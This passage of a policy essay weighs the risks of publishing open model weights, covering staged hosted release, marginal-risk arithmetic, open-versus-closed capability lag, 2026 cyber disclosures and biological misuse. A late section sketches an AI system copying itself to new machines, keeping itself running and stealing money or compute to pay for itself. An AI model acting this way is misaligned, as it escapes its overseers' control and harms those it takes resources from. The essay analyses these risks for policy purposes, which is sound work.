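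Both approaches also depend on finding the dangerous text in an enormous collection. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) discusses the alternative of confining dangerous knowledge to particular weights during training and then deleting those weights. A developer could host the complete model for trusted users and publish only the reduced one. But anyone could train the published model further, so this too may only delay an attacker.

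### Hosting first

A developer can also wait before publishing. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Thinking Machines now proposes widening access in stages. Defenders would use the hosted model first, and then the public would use it under monitoring. Vetted users could also fine-tune it on the company's machines. The company would publish the weights only if evidence from the earlier stages supported doing so. Until then, it could revoke anyone's access.

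Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning, so it has a commercial interest in this plan. It has not yet settled what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also favour tiered release, and suggest that some weights might go only to verified users. That would reduce the number of people who could misuse a model, but one leak would make the weights public.

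A developer that hosts a model before publishing its weights can discover gains that arrive during the hosting period. If Meta had hosted Llama 3.1 for a year before publishing it, and had allowed people to fine-tune it, Meta would have learned how much R1's reasoning traces could improve the model. Six months would have been too short. Any gains after publication would be as hard to undo as if Meta had never waited.

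Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Suppose a developer gives its new model a 1% chance of crossing a threshold in the first year and a 1% chance of crossing later. If the weights are public, a crossing adds $10 billion of harm. If the model is still hosted, the developer notices the crossing after $500 million of harm, withdraws the model and never publishes it. A year's delay costs users $60 million in lost benefits. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

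| | Publish now | Host for a year, then publish |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing in the first year | 1% × 10,000 = 100 | 1% × 500 = 5 |
| Crossing later | 1% × 10,000 = 100 | 1% × 10,000 = 100 |
| Delay | 0 | 60 |
| **Total** | **200** | **165** |

Hosting first is better by $35 million, although the model will probably never cross. More generally, let $q$ be the chance of a crossing at any time and $r$ the share of crossings that the developer would notice before publishing. If $H$ is the harm with public weights, $h$ the harm with a hosted model and $D$ the cost of delay, hosting first is better when

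$$q\,r\,(H-h)>D$$

In the example, the left side is 0.02 × 0.5 × 9,500 = 95, which is more than 60. But if the developer failed to notice half of the first-year crossings, it would later publish a dangerous model in those cases. The left side would then drop to 47.5, which is less than 60, so publishing immediately would be better. Hosting a model is therefore worth much less if nobody keeps looking for new ways to elicit its abilities.

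The developer faces the same choice again after a year. If the model hasn't crossed the threshold by then, there is still about a 1% chance that it will. If half of that chance falls in the second year, another year of hosting would prevent about $48 million of expected harm and cost $60 million, so the developer should now publish.

People will disagree most about $D$ and $H$. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that only open weights can make an AI truly the user's property, since a company can always change the terms of a hosted model. Someone who values this kind of ownership will see every year of delay as a large loss, and the developer's inability to take the model back as part of the appeal. The added harm depends on what other models and defenders can do by the time the model crosses the threshold.

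### One critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity gets only one critical try at controlling a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Engineers can usually learn from a failure and try again, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect this failure to kill everyone.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares, compares AI progress to nuclear fission. The reaction in a pile of uranium dies out if each neutron leads to slightly less than one new neutron on average, and runs away if it leads to slightly more, so a little extra uranium can make the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI may have such thresholds and that nobody knows how close they are. Their main argument doesn't depend on this possibility, but they see it as a reason to act before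 the danger is obvious.

If a model's weights were open, the critical try would come on the day of release instead of when the model crosses the threshold. In the earlier example with a safety margin of eight, the developer would have to make the right decision a year and a half before the model crosses it.

The phrase "one try" is too strong for most of the thresholds that developers use now. If a published model helped a group attack a power grid, the developer could not take the model back, but engineers could still repair the grid, police could look for the attackers, and other developers could reconsider their next releases.

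The claim applies in full only if crossing the threshold itself makes recovery impossible, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect of superintelligence. An old open-weight model is unlikely to be the first to cross such a threshold. In AISI's tests, for example, GPT-4o remained far behind newer models even with a much larger token budget. The risk would be greater if a developer published the weights of a model that was among the most capable of its time and already close to the threshold, because someone else could then push it across with a scaffold or fine-tuning.

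## Whether a late crossing still matters

A released model may take a year or more to cross a capability threshold. In that time, developers release stronger models, and defenders repair software and prepare for attacks. A critic can therefore accept that models improve after release, that a crossing may go unnoticed and that nobody can recall published weights, and still think a late crossing hardly matters.

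### Marginal risk

The critic is claiming that the old model's marginal risk, the harm it adds, is small. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that people should judge open models by this added risk. The US government's telecommunications agency used the same idea in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It counts a risk as marginal only if three conditions hold:

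- The risk is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines and smaller AI models.
- It comes from future open models, over and above those whose weights are already public.

The last condition suits a government deciding about the next release, since it can't undo earlier ones. But a model that crosses late is already public, so we have to compare, on the date of the crossing, the world with the old model and the world without it instead.

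For a single actor, let $C$ be the old model's effective capability, $A$ the most that the actor can get from anything else, and $R$ the level that an attack requires against current defences. All three are for the same date and budget. The old model makes the attack newly possible only if

$$A<R\le C$$

The hypothetical model from earlier reached 52% after sixteen months, against a threshold of 45%. The other numbers in this table are also invented.

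| Situation after sixteen months | $C$ | $A$ | $R$ | Does the old model matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else has changed | 52 | 30 | 45 | Yes |
| Defenders have repaired many flaws | 52 | 30 | 60 | No |
| A better open model is available | 52 | 70 | 45 | No |
| A better model exists, but its host blocks this actor | 52 | 30 | 45 | Yes |

A late crossing doesn't matter for a given actor if defences have improved faster than the old model has, or if the actor can get a good enough alternative just as easily. A better model that the actor can't use doesn't count as an alternative. An attack can also become cheaper or more likely even if it was already possible, so a full estimate would compare the expected harm with and without the crossing.

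Marginal risk can understate the danger when several models are over the threshold. If two open models have the same dangerous capability, removing either one alone changes nothing, so each has a marginal risk of zero even though together they may do great harm. NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another. A similar problem arises when each release is slightly more dangerous than the last, because each adds little risk but the total can still be large.

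NTIA also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that would justify withholding a model might emerge only after its release. In 2024 it found too little evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to track how long open models take to match closed ones.

### Time to prepare

That delay gives defenders time to prepare. Toner called it an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The most capable models keep getting more expensive to train, but any fixed level of capability, such as the level needed to help a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper to reproduce once somebody has reached it. Toner therefore expects that any attempt to indefinitely prevent such an ability from spreading would become more invasive and less effective every year.

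She would use the delay to make society harder to hurt. Her examples include helping operators of power and water systems rework their security, putting the newest models into defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had also urged governments to limit the spread of a capability and to reduce the harm it causes at any given level of spread.

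Defenders' preparation time starts when they can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when attackers can use it. Toner would start it earlier with better forecasts and end it later with modest delays before open release.

A late gain can cut it short. Toner concedes that new techniques might suddenly make models that have already spread much better at hacking. Suppose a closed model shows a dangerous ability in March, and the first new open model to match it will appear in September. In June, someone works out how to fine-tune an open model from the previous winter to the same level. The preparation time is then

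$$\min(T_{\text{new}},\,T_{\text{old}})-T_{\text{warning}}$$

where $T_{\text{new}}$ is September, $T_{\text{old}}$ is June and $T_{\text{warning}}$ is March. A government that watches only new releases would plan for six months and have three. If the person who fine-tunes the old model keeps quiet, the government won't learn that its time has run out.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Several groups have estimated how long new open models take to match closed ones:

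| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index of many benchmarks | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same index, since January 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Index of cyber benchmarks, for GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Internal cyber evaluations | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | 70 short cyber tasks, for GLM-5.2 | 4 |
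| AISI, mid-2026 | Simulated 32-step attack, for GLM-5.2 | just under 7 |

The figures differ partly because a model can be closer to the leaders in one skill than in another. On the short tasks, AISI allowed five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each. On the simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until the eleventh step and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble managing such a long task. In the second case, the model might get further with the same weights and a better scaffold. AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models' abilities and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

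The lag also differs between finding flaws and exploiting them. In Z.ai's own tests, reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, its model matched the best closed models at finding and confirming flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. The security firm Hacktron had eight models look for 15 already repaired flaws in a web application, using the same harness for each model. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini concluded in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that the open models still trailed by a narrow and shrinking margin. This pattern favours defenders while it lasts, because they mainly need to find flaws, whereas attackers have to exploit them.

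Even a precise estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones describes only the past. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months, but *How far behind are open models?* notes that it is unclear whether this lag should be dated to the closed model's release or later. The method can also exaggerate the lag, because the first model to pass a given score often does so by luck and benchmark-makers usually test more closed models than open ones.

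All these estimates compare models as they were when they were tested, soon after release. They don't measure how soon someone could bring an older open model up to the same level. They also don't measure how much of the interval defenders could use, since some closed models are available only to vetted users at first.

### Lambert and Anthropic on cyberattacks

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a security project built around Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that less careful actors might soon have similar abilities. "The fallout—for economies, public safety, and national security—could be severe," it wrote. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that by June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) no longer believed that anyone could limit such abilities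 to benign users.

In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, from April, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that people were exaggerating the danger of open models, though he found the case of Mythos more nuanced than earlier ones. In the autumn he went further, arguing that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos and that little seemed to have changed, though its weights had been public for over a month. Even if Mythos itself had become an open model in April, he wrote, the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

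The argument depends on GLM-5.3 being about as capable as Mythos Preview. The two models scored nearly the same on one benchmark of browser attacks in Anthropic's own tests, but on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 is level with the closed models of early 2026, which predate Mythos.

The dates matter even more, because the weights of GLM-5.3 came out more than four months after Anthropic's announcement, and defenders had spent those months using closed models to find and repair flaws. A quiet September after that preparation is weak evidence that April would have been quiet without it, but it does support Toner's view that the interval is useful.

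By the end of October, a wave of new security flaws had made Lambert nervous about his argument, though he largely stands by it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He doubts that "fine" was the right word for the expensive period he now expects, when the industry will have to change how it works with software. He also uses Epoch AI's attack on Firefox to show how much work remains after a model has built an attack, since the attacker still has to get someone to visit the prepared page.

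Lambert and Anthropic disagree less than their language suggests. Both expect more attacks and a lot of repair work, but they differ on whether the attacks will bring down services that people depend on. Two months without a disaster can't settle this, especially since Anthropic wrote only that the fallout "could" be severe, which is consistent with almost any outcome.

Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* suggests that attacks may lag behind ability because stolen code and customer data are hard to turn into money and criminals risk prison. If these are the main limits, an old model becoming more capable changes little, but it could change a lot if attackers mostly lack the skill to build working attacks.

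### The disclosures of October 2026

Security workers nicknamed October "Black October" after several serious flaws became public within days of each other. The two most alarming were in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Together known as PHP2Shell, they could let an outsider run commands on a server. Sundararajan's *Black October* says that the firm Calif discovered them with OpenAI's most advanced models, and that Google's Wiz discovered them with in-house models.

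PHP2Shell was a late discovery about software rather than a model. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that people had identified some of the underlying problems in 2024 but thought them too complex to exploit. Calif built working attacks in August 2026, using AI and human expertise.

Closed models also found many of the other flaws that became public around this time. Anthropic reported a flaw in Linux, an operating system that many servers use, and its Claude model wrote a working attack. According to a November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model produced 948 working attacks on a standard Linux desktop, at about $1,279 each. Those attacks give full control of the machine to someone who already has limited access.

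One of the best-known October incidents had a much simpler cause. The company eMudhra, which issues certificates that prove a website's identity, had generated eight secret keys incorrectly. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that one of the keys was 4, when it should have been an enormous random number.

None of these accounts reports that an open model found a flaw. The attackers' tools are harder to identify. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* describes a campaign that took control of 24 firewalls in four countries through PHP2Shell. The firm that uncovered the campaign found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' machines but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the attack. We therefore can't tell whether the attackers used an open model.

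Hacktron tested whether open models could have helped. It gave five models a working PHP2Shell attack and asked them to adapt it to a different website. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in about six. GLM-5.3, an open model, got the attack working locally but failed against the remote target after more than 20 hours. Two other open models never completed the first step. Hacktron works with OpenAI, so it has some interest in the comparison, and GLM-5.3 might succeed with a better setup. But the result fits the view that open models were not driving events in October.

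The objection depends more on how quickly defences improved. Defenders were well ahead of attackers in the case of Microsoft's October update, which fixed more than 1,400 flaws. Microsoft credited AI with finding so many, and Hackaday reported that attackers were already using only one of them.

Fixes help only after people install them. Hacktron cites Wiz data showing that the number of exposed machines vulnerable to PHP2Shell fell by about 67% in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one. Attackers also broke into home media servers running Plex, whose developer had released the fix more than two months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that 73% of PHP installations were running versions without active support.

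Publishing a repair can make an attack easier for a while. The repair shows where the flaw is, so a model that could never have found the flaw may still be able to exploit it, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that the median Firefox fix took 19 days to reach a release and that fixes for business software typically take many weeks or months. $R$ rises for people who update quickly and falls for people who don't.

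The objection therefore applies well to a browser that updates itself but poorly to neglected systems. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open models also help defenders, and his company used one during the break-in by OpenAI's agents. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Both can be right, because Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model immediately.

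### Biology

Defences against disease improve more slowly than software. A developer can distribute a software fix over the internet, but better outbreak detection takes laboratories and staff, and new vaccines take research, trials and factories. An old model's abilities could improve faster than these defences.

A single success may also be enough for a catastrophe, so a defense that stops 19 out of 20 attacks would be good against burglars but not against engineered viruses. Suppose 20 groups try to cause a pandemic over a decade, and each has a 0.5% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is $1-0.995^{20}$, or about 10%. If a model raises each group's chance to 1.5%, the chance of at least one success rises to about 26%, even though each group would still very likely fail.

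*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 essay, estimates that open models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only hosted models with good safeguards had that ability. Most of the total comes from a rise of "somewhat more than 0.1%" in the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay says killed about 30 million people. A rise of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the estimate relies heavily on the "somewhat more" and on the possibility of deadlier pandemics. The essay calls the figure quite uncertain.

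Its author did not want people to campaign against releasing such models. Open weights also let outside researchers study AI safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do, and the author thought these benefits might reduce the larger risk of AI systems taking control. A reader objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models. Another doubted the danger, because terrorists rarely use even the cheap and destructive methods they already have. The author agreed that few people would try, but thought the estimate required only a handful of slightly competent attempts.

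The main evidence that a late crossing may matter less concerns practical skill. In 2024 NTIA observed that information may not be the highest barrier to making such weapons, because producing the agent still takes suitable equipment and expertise. A randomised trial published in 2026 compared novices doing laboratory work with help from mid-2025 models to novices working without it. The models gave no clear advantage in completing the whole procedure.

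The trial is good evidence that a chatbot doesn't turn a novice into a virologist, but it could have missed a smaller effect. Suppose 5% of novices succeed without a model and 10% with one. With 75 people in each group, we would expect about four successes without a model and seven or eight with one, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial also can't show what newer models would add, or what the same models could do with better fine-tuning and tools. Nor did it test groups that include a trained biologist.

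In biology, better closed models do little to support the objection, because their hosts tightly restrict help with the subject. Astral Codex Ten interprets Claude Fable's readiness to refuse as a sign of how much Anthropic worries about bioterrorism. An old open model that crosses the threshold could therefore give an attacker help that wasn't available before, unless another open model is already as useful.

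Some defences could still arrive in time. According to the 2025 essay, strict screening of orders for synthetic DNA could remove most of the risk while models only help amateurs make known agents, but it would probably work less well once models can help with advanced weapons research. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) makes nine predictions about how the first large AI-enabled terrorist attack, whether cyber, chemical or biological, may happen. Such forecasts could help governments decide which defences to build first.

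### Systems that run on their own

A model might also cause harm by acting on its own, for instance by copying itself to new machines and keeping itself running. A better hacking tool replaces a worse one because people choose to use it, but a model acting on its own can keep running without anyone choosing it, even after better models exist. Those better models can still help people contain it. Astral Codex Ten argues that if the developers of closed models can control their own systems, a lead of about six months would let them warn the world and plan a response, and that defenders would keep an advantage afterwards.

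The system would also need to pay for its computing. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at their developers' advertised prices. If one copy used 100 million tokens a day, it would need about $17,000 a year with GLM-5.2 or $430 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A thousand copies would need about $17 million or $430,000 a year.

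Those prices are for hosted services, which could close the system's account. To avoid this, the system would need its own machines. Ten H100 processors, about what GLM-5.3 needs, would cost $480 a day at the $2 an hour each assumed earlier, or about $175,000 a year, though the processors could run many copies of the model at once.

The system can keep going only if it brings in more than it spends. Earning money by honest work would become increasingly hard for an old model, because newer models would do the same work better or more cheaply. Stealing money or computing time would avoid this limit but would also give people a reason to look for the system.

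Cost therefore limits a large population of old models much more than it limits a few copies. It also limits attacks that need many attempts. If an old model needs 100 attempts at $10 each and a newer open model needs one, the old model can carry out the attack for $1,000, but few attackers would choose it. If no better model is available, though, $1,000 would do little to deter an attack on a single valuable target.

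### The first open model to cross

The objection is most convincing for models that have fallen far behind other open models. Once a newer open model has crossed the threshold and costs no more to run, an older one that crosses later gives attackers almost no new capability. The leading open models change every few months, so the objection probably applies to most older open models.

This argument is much less convincing for the first open model to cross the threshold, because no other open model is as useful at that point, and the model may cross after its release. Suppose the threshold is 45% and the best open model scores 40% when its developer publishes it. Its successor, due five months later, will score 50%. If someone writes a scaffold that brings the current model to 45% after two months, attackers get the ability three months before the successor would have given it to them, and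 defenders have three months less to prepare.

The loss is larger if the successor's weights are never published. Its developer may see the 50% and decide to keep them private, or a government may forbid their release. Attackers would then have no better open model, and the old one would stay useful until defences caught up. A late crossing matters more when developers and governments are careful about new releases, because the objection depends on somebody else publishing a model at least as dangerous.
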